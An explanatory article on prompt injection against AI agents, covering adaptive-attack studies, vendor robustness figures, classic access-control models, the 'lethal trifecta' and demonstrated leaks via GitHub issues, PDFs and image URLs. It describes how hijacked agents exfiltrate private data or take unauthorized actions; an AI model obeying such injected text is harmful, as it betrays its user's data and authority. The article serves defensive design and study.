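# Prompt injection: from leaked data to unauthorized actions

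## How text that an agent reads can change what it does

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model. The attacker writes instructions into something the model will read, such as an email, a web page or a shared document, and the model acts on them even though neither its user nor its developer asked it to. The attacker doesn't need a stolen password or a bug in the code, because the attack exploits how language models take in text.

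### From language model to agent

A language model is a program that takes text and produces a likely continuation, one token (a short word or a piece of one) at a time. Once developers have trained it on vast amounts of writing and then on examples of good behaviour, it answers questions and follows instructions fairly reliably. It can use only what it learned in training and the text in its context window. That text includes the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, and everything added since.

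Such a program can only write text. To let it do more, developers give the model a list of functions that ordinary software can run, such as searching a mailbox or fetching a page. When the model writes a request for one of them in the agreed format, known as a tool call, the surrounding software runs the function and pastes the result into the context window.

An agent is a language model that uses tools to work towards a goal. It reads its context, chooses a step, makes a tool call and reads the result, then repeats this loop until it reaches the goal or gives up. A session is one run with one context window. A new session starts with a fresh context, so hostile text from the old session carries over only if the agent saved it somewhere the new session will read.

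Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a proposal for limiting what agents may do that draws on the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta", describes a hypothetical assistant called Email-Bot. It reads incoming mail from various senders, searches the user's inbox for context, and sends replies for the user. Suppose the user asks for a summary of the morning's mail. The model calls a tool that fetches the unread messages, and the software adds them to the model's context window. One sender asks for the date of a meeting, so the model searches the inbox, finds the date and sends a reply. The same context window now holds the developer's rules, the user's request, a dozen messages from different people and some old correspondence.

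### One stream of text

Conventional software can keep instructions and data apart. A shop's database, for example, can store a customer's name in a field that the software never runs as code, whatever the customer types there. A language model instead receives the system prompt, the user's request and a stranger's email as one sequence of tokens, and has to infer from wording and position which parts to act on.

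Developers insert labels to show where a user's turn begins or where a tool's output starts, and they train models to give the labelled parts different weight. But the labels are part of the same sequence as the text they mark, and the model has only a learned tendency to respect them, which no other software enforces. StruQ, one published defence, trains a model to ignore commands that appear in the data portion of its input. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) defeated it in every case they tried, mostly with injected text that imitated a message from the system.

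In Meta's example, the attack starts with a spam email. Once Email-Bot reads it, the injected instructions make the bot search the inbox and send the user's private messages to the attacker, using search and send permissions that it has for good reasons. The same email could instead make the bot send phishing messages to the user's friends. The user does not have to open the spam or click on anything. Security engineers use the term "untrusted input" for any content that an attacker could have written or altered. For Email-Bot, that covers nearly everything that arrives, since anyone who knows the address can write to it.

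In indirect prompt injection, the instructions come from third-party content that the agent reads while doing its job. In direct prompt injection, the user types them to try to override the developer's rules. Jailbreaking is similar to direct prompt injection, and people often confuse it with prompt injection in general. Nasr and colleagues distinguish the two by whose intentions the attacker is working against. A jailbreaker is a user who wants something the model's designer has forbidden, typically content that could harm the public, whereas in a prompt injection an outsider turns the system against its user and harms the user's data or files.

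Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a jailbreaker has to get around that training. Someone who attacks Email-Bot often doesn't have to, because forwarding a message is an ordinary thing for an email assistant to do. It is wrong here because the wrong person asked for it, and the content of the request may not show that.

### Why filtering is hard

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) explains why the company does not rely on a filter, a second program that inspects incoming text and removes attacks. Early attacks could be as simple as adding a command for visiting AI systems to a Wikipedia article. As models learned to ignore those, attackers moved towards social engineering, which means deceiving people with a plausible pretext. One attack on ChatGPT, which outside researchers reported to OpenAI in 2025, was an email that looked like a routine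 follow-up about a staff restructuring. It used the assistant's ability to look up information and submit it elsewhere to try to send an employee's name and address to an outside destination. In testing, it worked half the time when the user made one particular research request.

Detecting such a message with a filter is much the same problem as detecting a lie, often without the context that would expose it. OpenAI compares the agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to mislead the worker, so it has other systems cap the refunds and flag suspicious messages. On this view, the designer should assume that manipulation will sometimes succeed and limit what it can achieve.

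That advice would be too pessimistic if better training or filters could stop every attack. Researchers usually test this by measuring the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. The rate means little unless we also know how many attempts the attacker had and whether the attacker could learn from them. A static test replays a fixed set of known attacks, while in an adaptive attack the attacker studies the defence and revises each attempt based on the response to the last one.

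### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

The best evidence on the gap between the two comes from *The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They studied 12 published defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaking. Some change the prompt, for instance by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. Others train the model on examples of attacks or put a separate detector in front of it. Two run a hidden check that an attacker supposedly cannot anticipate.

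The researchers used four kinds of attack against these, all built on one loop of proposing a text, scoring its effect, keeping the best candidates and trying again. Gradient-based attacks use the model's internal mathematics to find tokens that push it towards a target output. In reinforcement-learning attacks, a second language model writes the attacks, and its developers update its weights according to how well they work. Search-based attacks also use a language model to propose variations, but they leave its weights alone and keep a growing pool of promising candidates. For the fourth kind, the researchers asked people to write the attacks.

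Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences, although the original reports for the majority gave rates near zero. Two defences that reword the prompt had let through as little as 1% of the static attacks in AgentDojo, a simulated office environment for testing agents, but the search attack beat both more than 95% of the time. The attack success rate against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, rose from 2% to 96%. Attacks succeeded in 71% of cases even against PIGuard, the most resistant of the detectors. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model, PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

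GPT-5 Mini, with no added defence, resisted every static attack, but the search attack succeeded against it in 75% of scenarios, with a median of 58 queries before the first success. Anyone who ran only the static test would have wrongly concluded that the model was immune.

For the human attacks, the researchers held a contest with over 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants wrote text for the agent to read in a tool's output and could watch its reasoning and tool calls as it responded. Together, they defeated every challenge. Both people and the search program attempted 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each, while the program, with up to 800 queries per scenario, succeeded in 69%. The best individual who tried the whole set succeeded in 75%.

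Although the crowd succeeded, many of its submissions failed. In one challenge on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the MELON defence cut the proportion of successful submissions from 11.1% to 0.4%. That helps against an attacker who gives up quickly, but not much against a patient one. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors are useful for stopping unsophisticated attempts.

The study's setup limits how far its conclusion applies. The researchers gave the attackers generous computing budgets, and in the detector tests they fed the detector's confidence score back to the attack, which few real attackers would see. They tested whether a defence could be broken and left the question of how many resources that would take for later work. They also left out designs in which the agent settles its plan before reading any untrusted text, because injected text could not succeed against those designs in most of the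 chosen scenarios. The result therefore applies to defences that depend on a model recognising or resisting an attack, not to every way of building an agent.

### What the 2026 models achieve

All of this predates the current generation of models, which resist injection far better, according to the system cards that developers publish to report a new model's safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results on 1,810 attacks collected by Gray Swan, a firm that runs contests and tools for attacking AI systems. With 15 attempts per scenario, attackers had an estimated 8.5% chance of success against Astra, compared with 27.0% against its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's own automated tests, Astra withstood 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23%, so failures fell from about one in 27 to about one in 480. However, OpenAI trains Astra against the same family of automated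 attacker, so those tests are probably easier to withstand than new attacks from outsiders.

Anthropic reported lower figures for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026: 0.2% on a single attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. That 2.0% is not directly comparable with Astra's 8.5% because the sets of attacks differ. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0% in Anthropic's comparison and 27.0% in OpenAI's, which also drew on a later contest. In its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic claims that the newer Claude Mythos 5.1 achieved the company's best result yet on this external benchmark.

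These headline numbers come from fixed collections of strong attacks. Anthropic, citing Nasr and colleagues, warns that testing against such collections can give false reassurance, so it also tested Opus 5 against attackers that had adapted through repeated trials. The results below are for the model with extended thinking, a mode in which it reasons at length before acting.

| Where Opus 5 was working | Attempts per scenario | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken at least once | Scenarios broken with added safeguards |
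|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Using a web browser | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

The first two rows show that a per-attempt success rate can hide how widely attacks succeed. Per attempt, Opus 5 was about equally robust at coding and at operating a computer. But the successful attacks in the computer tests, roughly 15 out of 2,800 attempts, all fell in one scenario, while those in coding were spread over a third of the scenarios. A designer whose agent writes code would want to know the share of scenarios in which attacks succeeded. Even that share may make the model look more robust than it is, because Anthropic's coding attacker had practised on earlier models and not on Opus 5.

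A model's robustness can also vary between settings. Claude Mythos 5 was slightly harder to attack than Opus 5 when writing code, but in the browser tests, without safeguards, attackers succeeded in 71 of 129 scenarios. VentureBeat reported a similar difference for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. It withstood all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When it worked through a graphical interface, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases (57.1% with safeguards on).

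The zero in the browser row is the strongest evidence for optimism. Opus 5 achieved it with a filter on incoming tool results and a second classifier that can block dangerous tool calls, and an attack has to beat both. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* took its title from that result, but also recalled that OpenAI had conceded in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved. The result doesn't rule that out. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of what attackers might try, attacks could still succeed in a little over 2% of scenarios. They are not a random sample, because future attackers will try things that nobody has yet put in a test.

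Anthropic fairly points out that its testers could optimise against the scenarios they were scored on, while a real attacker usually cannot see the target system and risks detection with every failed attempt. That argument is weaker for email, because the attacker does not need to try the same target twice. Suppose that 100,000 people use Email-Bot and each receives one hostile message that works 0.2% of the time, the single-attempt rate for Opus 5. About 200 of the bots would follow the message's instructions. The rate would surely be lower for ordinary spam, and might be much higher for a message written by someone who had studied Email-Bot. Either way, some of the bots would comply, and the harm would depend on what each was able to do.

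## Leaking data and taking unauthorized action as two kinds of harm

A hijacked Email-Bot can pass the user's private mail to someone who shouldn't have it, or it can use its tools to change something against the user's wishes. The same send tool can be used for both, but an attacker needs different things for each, so a designer has to take away different things to prevent each.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

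Security engineers classify harms to information by which of three properties they damage. Confidentiality means that only people entitled to see the information see it. Integrity means that nobody improperly alters or destroys it, and availability means that people entitled to use it can access it when they need it. US federal law defines information security by the same three properties. In the text on GovInfo, the government's online archive, integrity also covers authenticity, meaning that a message really comes from its apparent sender.

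A leak is a breach of confidentiality. Engineers call it exfiltration when an attacker causes private data to be sent to someone who should not have it. An unauthorized action is a breach of integrity, availability or both, through a state-changing tool call that the person or organization the agent works for did not authorize. A state-changing call alters something outside the model, such as a record, file, setting or bank balance.

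If Email-Bot forwards the inbox to a stranger, it breaches only confidentiality. The messages remain intact, and the user may never notice. Meta's Email-Bot has no delete tool. If its developers added one and the bot deleted mail, the user would lose records, though no outsider would learn anything. That would be a loss of integrity and, unless there was a backup, of availability too. Phishing messages to the user's friends are harder to classify because they don't change or remove any files. They count as a breach of integrity because integrity includes authenticity, and the friends get messages that appear to come from the user, who never wrote or approved them.

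The three properties are an imperfect fit because they describe information, and an agent that unlocks a front door does harm that has little to do with information. We could call the state of the lock a record that somebody altered improperly, but that would be a strained way to describe a burglary risk. The definition of a state-changing action is therefore broader and covers changes to anything outside the model that a tool can alter.

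### A program that serves two masters

Long before language models, engineers knew of programs that outsiders could trick into misusing their permissions. The best-known example is in Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's system had a compiler that let users name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also stored statistics about its own use in its home directory, so the operators had given it permission to write to files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. A user once named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's permission, so the compiler overwrote the billing records.

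According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user who started it and the operators who gave it its permission, and had no way to keep them apart. "Confused deputy" now means any program tricked into misusing authority it legitimately holds.

Hardy also explained why the obvious repairs fail. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written, and became wrong only when the operators later added the permission. Checking for the name of the billing file would leave other sensitive files unprotected, and blocking the whole directory would stop legitimate requests. Tymshare's engineers tried letting a program state which of its two authorities it was using, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. A user who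 may not write to the billing file has no such reference to give the compiler, and so can't trick the compiler into writing to it.

Email-Bot is also a confused deputy, since it acts with the user's authority and reads messages from anyone who can send it mail. It is harder to protect than the compiler in one respect, because the compiler's programmers knew which file name came from a user and which they had written themselves, whereas a language model receives everything in one sequence of tokens. The harm Hardy described was the destruction of data. The user who typed the file name learned and received nothing, and the harm required only a hostile input and permission to write.

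### Access rules for secrecy and for integrity

The US military cared first about secrets. In the 1970s the Air Force wanted computers that people with different clearances could share, but ordinary protections were not enough. According to Cryptosmith's *MLS Introduction*, an operating system could usually keep users' programs apart, but it couldn't prevent someone with a Secret clearance from tricking a Top Secret user into releasing information through a Trojan horse, a program that secretly does something its user would not have chosen.

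David Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula, who worked at the research organization MITRE, devised the standard answer. Every program and every file gets a security level, and the program's level comes from the clearance of the person running it. Lecture slides from Portland State University (2008) give the two rules as slogans. Under "no read up", a program may not read a file above its own level. Under "no write down", a program that has a secret file open may write only to files at least as secret. In symbols, for a program s and a file o:

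- s may read o only if level(s) ≥ level(o)
- s may write to o only if level(s) ≤ level(o)

The "no write down" rule defeats the Trojan horse. The hijacked program can still read the secret, but it can't put it anywhere that a person with a lower clearance could look. The protection holds even if the program is dishonest, because the rule restricts where the program can write.

These rules don't protect data from corruption, though. A program with no clearance may write to a Top Secret file that it isn't allowed to read. Kenneth Biba's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (MITRE, 1977) addressed this problem. Biba called improper modification "sabotage", which could be direct, when the saboteur writes into a protected database, or indirect, when the saboteur supplies data or a procedure that the victim then uses. He compared the direct kind to attacking a person with a knife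 and the indirect kind to poisoning their food. Prompt injection is indirect sabotage. Biba recognized that this kind is harder to police because the system has to know, at every access, where the information originally came from and what path it took. Engineers now call a mark that records this history a taint.

Biba's best-known policy reverses Bell and LaPadula's rules. A program may not read data less trustworthy than itself or write to data more trustworthy than itself. His low-water mark policy lets a program read less trustworthy data, but the program's integrity level then drops to that of the data, according to slides from Purdue University. Under this policy, Email-Bot would start the morning at the user's integrity level and drop to a stranger's when it opened the first piece of spam. Strangers may add mail to the user's inbox but not delete any, so from then on Email-Bot couldn't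 delete any either. Some recent agent designs enforce rules of this sort.

An agent that has to protect both secrets and records needs two separate labels on its data. Ray (2018), in lecture slides for Colorado State University, points out that a single label makes the secrecy and integrity models conflict. Under the secrecy rule, a program can read a file only if level(s) ≥ level(o), and under the integrity rule, only if level(s) ≤ level(o). With one label, it could read only files at exactly its own level, and no information would ever move between levels. Secrecy and trustworthiness also differ in ordinary mail. A settlement offer from the other side's lawyer is confidential but untrustworthy, while a press release from the user's employer is trustworthy but not secret.

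### What an attacker needs for each harm

We can now state the conditions. Let U mean that text an attacker wrote can reach the model's context window, and S that the agent can read a secret or already has one in its context. X means that the agent has some way to get data out to the attacker. E means that the agent can, with nobody else's agreement, use a tool whose effect matters. Reading ∧ as "and" and ⇒ as "requires":

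- leak ⇒ U ∧ S ∧ X
- unauthorized action ⇒ U ∧ E

These conditions are specific to prompt injection, since an agent can also leak or delete things by mistake. They can't be used to predict how often an attack will work. But if injected text sometimes succeeds, as the results with adaptive attackers suggest, then the harm can happen with any agent that meets the conditions.

| What the hijacked Email-Bot does | Private data it must disclose | Route it needs to the attacker | Tool that does the damage | Property it violates |
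|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards the inbox to a stranger | The user's mail | An outside address | Send | Confidentiality |
| Deletes mail | None | None | Delete | Integrity and availability |
| Sends phishing messages to friends | None | None | Send | Integrity (authenticity) |

The send tool appears in both rows, as the way out for data in one and as the consequential tool in the other, so the tools can't be divided into leaking ones and acting ones.

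If the developers remove Email-Bot's ability to search old mail, the attacker can steal much less, but deletion is as easy as before. If they let it write only to people in the user's address book, the stranger receives nothing, but the phishing attack still works because its targets, the user's friends, are in the address book. Email-Bot may have to look up the friends' addresses, which are private data, but it doesn't disclose them to the attacker. An attacker who already knows some of the friends could instead supply their addresses in the hostile message.

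The difference between three conditions and two seems to depend only on how we count them. E combines a tool with some authority over a thing people value, and if we listed those separately, both formulas would have three terms. (Meta's rule does something like this by treating access to sensitive systems as a property of its own.) The more important difference is which remedies work. Withholding private data and blocking outside communication are two standard ways to stop leaks, but neither prevents a deletion.

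A malicious instruction can make an agent install software or modify system settings even if the agent has no access to private data. A list of conditions for an attack can obscure this. In *ASTELD*, a scheme for classifying agent platforms, Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) list private data, untrusted content and the ability to "communicate with or act upon external services". They correctly write that when all three are present, a malicious instruction can make the agent exfiltrate data, install software or modify system settings. But if a developer relied on this list and removed only the private data, an attacker could still make the agent install software.

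### Cases that are hard to sort

Some attacks do both kinds of harm in one step. Suppose injected text makes Email-Bot email the user's accountant and copy in a stranger. The email quotes a private contract and asks the accountant to cancel a payment. The stranger learns the terms of the contract, and the accountant gets an instruction the user never gave. To separate the two harms, we can ask which effects would remain if the message contained nothing private. The accountant would still get the false instruction, but no contract terms would be disclosed. So the tool call caused one leak and one unauthorized action, and someone counting incidents should record both.

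A stolen password is harder to classify, because the harms come at different times. Suppose Email-Bot forwards an old message containing a password, and the next day the attacker logs in and moves money. By the definitions above, the agent leaked data but took no unauthorized action, because the attacker made the transfer without any tool call. Still, a developer who concluded that the user's money was safe because Email-Bot had no payment tool would have been wrong. The value of a secret has to include whatever it gives access to. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) includes account takeover among the consequences of disclosure.

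An unauthorized action can also cause a leak. If Email-Bot can edit the mailbox's settings, injected text could make it add a rule that forwards all future mail to an outside address. Adding the rule takes only U and E. Mail then leaks over the following weeks without the agent doing anything more or ever calling the send tool. Removing Email-Bot's permission to send therefore doesn't establish that X is false if another of its tools could open a way for data to leave.

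Web requests cause the most confusion because fetching a page looks like reading, but each request also sends out an address that the agent may have composed itself. If the attacker owns the server at that address, the attacker receives any data in the address. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) described this in *Not what you've signed up for*, the paper that introduced indirect prompt injection. In one of their tests, injected text made a chatbot coax users into giving their real names, which it could then send out in a search query or a page request. Díaz and colleagues describe a version in which the agent makes no request. It puts the data in the address of an image in its answer, and the application that displays the answer sends the data out by loading the image.

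So X holds for nearly any agent with unrestricted web access, even if all its tools are labeled "read-only". E may hold too, because an agent can take an action just by opening a link. On some websites, that is enough to confirm an email address or cancel a booking.

### How earlier authors divided the harms

Greshake and colleagues adapted an existing list of cyber threats to sort attacks by the attacker's goal: information gathering, fraud, intrusion, malware, manipulated content or loss of availability. They demonstrated these attacks on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, and on their own assistants, which had simulated tools for searching, fetching pages, handling email and storing notes. They showed that the attacks were possible but did not measure how often they would work.

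Only information gathering is plainly a leak. The other categories are a mixture, and the email worm listed under malware shows that the paper anticipated unauthorized actions. An assistant reads a hostile message and forwards it to the contacts in the user's address book, whose assistants can do the same. The worm passes on the attacker's text and need not reveal anything about the user.

In another demonstration, the injected text got the assistant to save part of the attack in its long-term notes. The researchers then reset the assistant. It behaved normally until a user asked it to read the last conversation from its notes, and then it followed the attacker's instructions again. In the formulas, U can therefore be true in a session where nobody has sent the agent anything hostile.

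Fraud and manipulated content fit neither formula very well. Bing Chat could steer users towards a phishing page, or give a false summary of a document, without changing or disclosing anything itself. The harm comes when a person believes the answer. Meta's rule explicitly excludes misinformation in an agent's response as a lower-consequence outcome. It often is, but Greshake and colleagues worried about people who rely on such summaries for medical, financial or legal decisions.

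A year later, the six had become two. Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *InjecAgent*, built a benchmark of 1,054 test cases by combining 17 ordinary user requests with 62 attacker instructions. Thirty of the instructions aimed at "direct harm", such as transferring money or unlocking a door, and 32 at "data stealing". The scoring followed the structure of the two harms. A direct-harm attack succeeded if the agent's next step was to call the harmful tool. For data stealing, the agent had to fetch the private data and then also email it to the attacker. (The division wasn't perfectly clean. One of the direct-harm examples moves private files into a temporary folder, where the danger is presumably that someone else will read them.)

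Data stealing succeeded more often than direct harm against GPT-4, even though it took an extra step. When GPT-4 worked from written instructions about how to use tools, data stealing succeeded in 31.9% of valid cases and direct harm in 14.7%. Data stealing was also more successful in 14 of the 20 agents for which Zhan and colleagues give full results. Their explanation is that the harmful tools looked harmful, so the models were reluctant to use them, while fetching a record seemed innocent. Once GPT-4 had fetched the data, it went on to send it 97.7% of the time.

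These are old models and simple attacks, so the figures are not useful as estimates for today. The pattern still shows a limit of the formulas. Designers can count the conditions to see how many places there are to break an attack, but how often a model falls for it depends on other things, including how suspicious the request looks.

Díaz and colleagues, writing for Google, also settled on two risks, which they called rogue actions and sensitive data disclosure. Rogue actions are unintended, harmful or policy-violating behaviour, whether or not there is an attacker. For example, an agent asked to email Mike might pick the wrong Mike. Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment*, a questionnaire for developers, keeps this wide definition, so a rogue action may be accidental or the result of prompt injection.

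The two risks overlap more than their names suggest. Díaz and colleagues give an agent that leaks user data as an example of a rogue action caused by prompt injection, and the disclosures they describe are largely actions, such as visiting a crafted address or hiding secrets in the notes that accompany a code change. The overlap arises because rogue actions are defined by how the agent behaves and disclosure by what the victim loses. This matters little in a paper recommending precautions against both, but the categories would be a poor basis for counting which harm is more common.

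Willison praised the pairing as clear and concise but was less happy with the remedy. Another paper on agent design had stated that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger any consequential action. He thought Google's paper skirted this point. The requirement concerns only U and E, not secrets.

### Sources, sinks and the refund worker

OpenAI's March 2026 account of its defences uses an older idea from software security, that an attacker needs both a source and a sink. A source is a way to influence a system, and a sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. For an agent, the source is usually untrusted content, and the sink might be sending information to a third party, following a link or using some other tool.

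This gives two conditions for every attack, including leaks, which seems to contradict the formulas above. The phrase "in the wrong context" covers the missing condition. Sending an email is fairly harmless when the agent has no private information, but it becomes a sink for leaks once the agent can access a secret. A delete tool connected to real mail is in a dangerous context from the start.

According to OpenAI, in most of the attacks it sees against ChatGPT, the attacker tries to get the assistant to send secret information from a conversation to a third party. Most of these attacks fail because the model refuses. For the rest, OpenAI built a check called Safe Url, which is meant to detect when the assistant is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. The check then either shows the user the data and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the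 agent to find another way. It also covers searches and page visits, which can leak data even though they look like reading, but it doesn't stop an agent from deleting something.

OpenAI's comparison with a customer-service worker illustrates unauthorized action. The worker can issue refunds, but the employer caps how much each customer can receive. One customer claims that a refund never arrived, and another threatens harm if there isn't one. The customers are the source, and the refund is the sink. This is U ∧ E with a human deputy, because no secret is involved and nothing needs to leave except the money. The cap is a deterministic control, meaning that ordinary software enforces it without relying on anyone's judgement, including the model's.

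Google has since published a working example, an open-source customer-support agent that handles returns, which Help Net Security describes in *Google’s $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust*. Its developers assumed that an attacker might manipulate the agent, and they put safeguards outside the model to verify its actions, restrict the code it generates and block potentially dangerous requests.

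The comparison with human workers is limited because a lie that fools one worker may not fool the next, while a company may run thousands of copies of the same model, all open to the same trick. A cap per customer doesn't help much against someone who can pose as many customers, so the company would also need a cap on the total.

Caps also can't limit some harms. UT Austin's *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, a set of course slides that borrows OpenAI's framing, ranks a coding agent's sinks by how much scrutiny they need. Uploading to the network needs the most, because "disclosure has no undo", and publishing or deploying code comes next, because other people will build on it. The agent may edit files in its own working copy freely, since version control can restore them. Some actions can't be undone either, such as sending a phishing message, so the ranking doesn't match the division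 between leaks and actions. But it explains why the refund worker is a better model for some permissions than for others. If the worker issues wrongful refunds of $20, a $200 cap stops them after the tenth. But a worker who tells a violent ex-husband where a customer now lives does all the damage in the first call. The employer can prevent that only by limiting which records the worker can open or whom the worker can tell.

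## The lethal trifecta

A leak through prompt injection requires three things together, and people want each of them in an assistant. Willison, who had earlier coined the term "prompt injection", gave the combination a name of its own in June 2025. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned that an attacker can steal a user's data if one agent has all of the following:

- Access to private data, which is one of the most common reasons for giving an agent tools at all.
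- Exposure to untrusted content, through any mechanism that could bring the model text or images that an attacker controls.
- The ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry stolen data out.

Simon Willison wrote mainly for people who combine ready-made tools. A developer who controls a whole application can build other defences into it, but a user can only choose which tools to connect.

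### The argument

Willison doesn't number his steps, but the argument runs roughly like this:

1. A language model follows instructions that it finds in the content it reads.
2. It can't reliably tell whose instructions they are.
3. A filter that stops most attacks still fails against someone who keeps trying.
4. To steal data through an agent, an attacker needs all three capabilities.
5. So the only dependable protection is to make sure that the agent lacks at least one of them.

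Hardly anyone disputes the opening premise that models follow plain-language instructions, since that is what makes them useful. Whether they can tell a user's instructions from a stranger's is an empirical question, and the evidence has changed since 2025. That year, Willison listed 14 products in which he had seen this kind of theft demonstrated since April 2023, plus three more from the preceding few weeks.

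The best evidence against Willison's view came in August 2026. His *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* describes a test that Anthropic commissioned from an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, which tried 72 injection scenarios on the coding agent Claude Code. Anthropic had not seen the scenarios. The agent ran in auto mode, in which software decides whether a command may run without asking the user. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three current Claude models. Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic said the company should have titled its post "defeating the lethal trifecta".

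Willison said he would love to believe it but wanted independent confirmation. He also doubted that auto mode could catch a malicious software package whose setup instructions looked ordinary. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who has spent years attacking agents, then bypassed auto mode. According to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, when a user asked the agent to summarise a web page, the attacker's code ran on the user's machine in up to 80% of Rehberger's attempts. The agent was running Opus 5, one of the three models Trajectory Labs had tested.

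The two results are compatible because Trajectory Labs measured how often a prepared set of attacks worked, while Rehberger developed one attack against one product until it worked. Willison's premise still holds, but his remark that an attacker can "easily" trick such an agent is less accurate than it was.

His premise about filters rests partly on arithmetic. Vendors often claim to catch 95% of attacks, which he calls a failing grade in web security, and he has since said the same of 99%. If each attempt independently had a 5% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is about 50% after 14 attempts and 90% after 45. A 99% filter would raise those counts to 69 and 230, which a program can easily reach. Real attempts aren't independent, so an attacker who learns from failures will do better than the formula predicts, and one who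 faces a scenario that resists every attack will do worse.

*The Economist* drew a different lesson from the same unreliability in September 2025. Victorian engineers overbuilt because they couldn't trust their iron, and the magazine suggested that AI engineers should likewise think in terms of tolerances and redundancy. Willison agreed that software built on language models resembles physical engineering, but he rejected the approach for security because an adversary will look for the 1% of cases that fail. He seems right about attackers. The analogy works better for accidents, such as an agent deleting the wrong folder, because nobody is searching for the conditions that cause them.

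The claim that theft needs all three capabilities is close to true by definition, but a user who relies on it has to know which capabilities an agent really lacks, and that is often hard to tell.

### One connector with all three

Many assistants connect to outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for plugging in tools. Willison worried that users would assemble the trifecta without noticing, by adding one tool that reads private files and another that reads the web. GitHub's official connector showed that a single tool could be enough to create it.

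GitHub stores software projects in repositories, which can be public or private. Anyone can file an "issue", such as a bug report, on a public one. For Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), the security researchers Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner set up a demonstration account with several private repositories and a public one containing a Pacman game. They filed an issue with hostile instructions in the public repository. The account's user then asked Claude 4 Opus, a leading model at the time, to look at the open issues.

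The agent read the planted issue and fetched information from the private repositories. It put that information into a pull request (a proposed code change) on the public repository, where anyone could read it. The pull request revealed the names of private projects and the user's salary and plan to move to South America. The issue was the untrusted content, the private repositories held the private data, and the pull request was the means of sending that data out.

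The connector worked correctly, carrying out the agent's requests with permissions the user had granted, so GitHub could not fix the problem by patching its server. Claude Desktop, the application in the demonstration, asks users to confirm each tool call by default, but many users choose to allow all calls and stop watching them.

Invariant Labs, which sells security software for agents, recommended limiting an agent to one repository per session, a rule that ordinary software could enforce. An agent that has read issues in a public repository then can't open a private one, and an agent that starts in a private repository can't write to a public one. The user keeps all three capabilities but never has all of them in the same session.

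### How wide the way out is

People who hear "external communication" may think of email. Willison's definition also covers any tool that can make a web request, load an image or show the user a link to click. He called the possible routes "almost limitless". Security researchers demonstrated the following attacks in 2025:

| Product | Where the hostile text came in | Permission used as the way out | Data exposed |
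|---|---|---|---|
| Supabase's database connector | A customer's support ticket | Adding a message to the ticket | Stored access tokens |
| Notion's agent | A PDF with hidden text | Searching the web | A client list |
| Salesforce's Agentforce | A sales enquiry form | Showing an image in its answer | Sales leads' email addresses |
| Google's Antigravity coding tool | A web page posing as a technical guide | Opening a page in a browser | Code and cloud credentials |

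Salesforce and Google had both used lists of approved domains to restrict where data could go. One domain on Salesforce's list had expired, so the researchers registered it. Google's default list included a service that lets anyone set up an address and see the requests sent to it.

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, had a similar weakness in January 2026. Its list of approved domains included Anthropic's own servers, and researchers showed that the agent could upload a user's files there to the attacker's account. Approving a domain restricts which company receives the data, but not which of that company's customers can read it.

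Restricting email to the user's own inbox also left a way for data to leak. In May 2026, Willison reported that Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send the user messages without approval. Opening a message could load an image from an outside server, and the request for that image could include a link that let the attacker download the user's files.

Such leaks are easy to miss. In experiments with agents that automatically preview web links, *Silent Egress* (2026) found that an attacker could make the agent send an unintended outgoing request about 89% of the time, while the agent still gave the user a harmless-looking answer. Checks on the answer text missed 95% of the successful attacks. Checks on network traffic are more informative, but a check that inspects each request separately can miss a secret sent in pieces. Splitting the secret did, however, reduce one of the paper's measures of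 leakage by 73%.

### How vendors close it

Despite all these routes, Willison thinks an agent's ability to send data out is generally the easiest of the three capabilities to remove. Users connect an agent to private data because they want help with it, so removing that access defeats the purpose. Untrusted content is hard to keep out because it arrives in many forms. After researchers stole a secret through a support ticket, the makers of the coding tool Cursor advised users to connect only to sources of trusted content, which would rule out most support tickets. An agent that can't contact arbitrary servers can still read, summarise and draft. Software can also enforce this restriction deterministically, by comparing each address with a rule.

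There is still a drawback. An OpenAI help page gives the example of a car search link that includes the user's location, London. The link is useful because it passes on information about the user.

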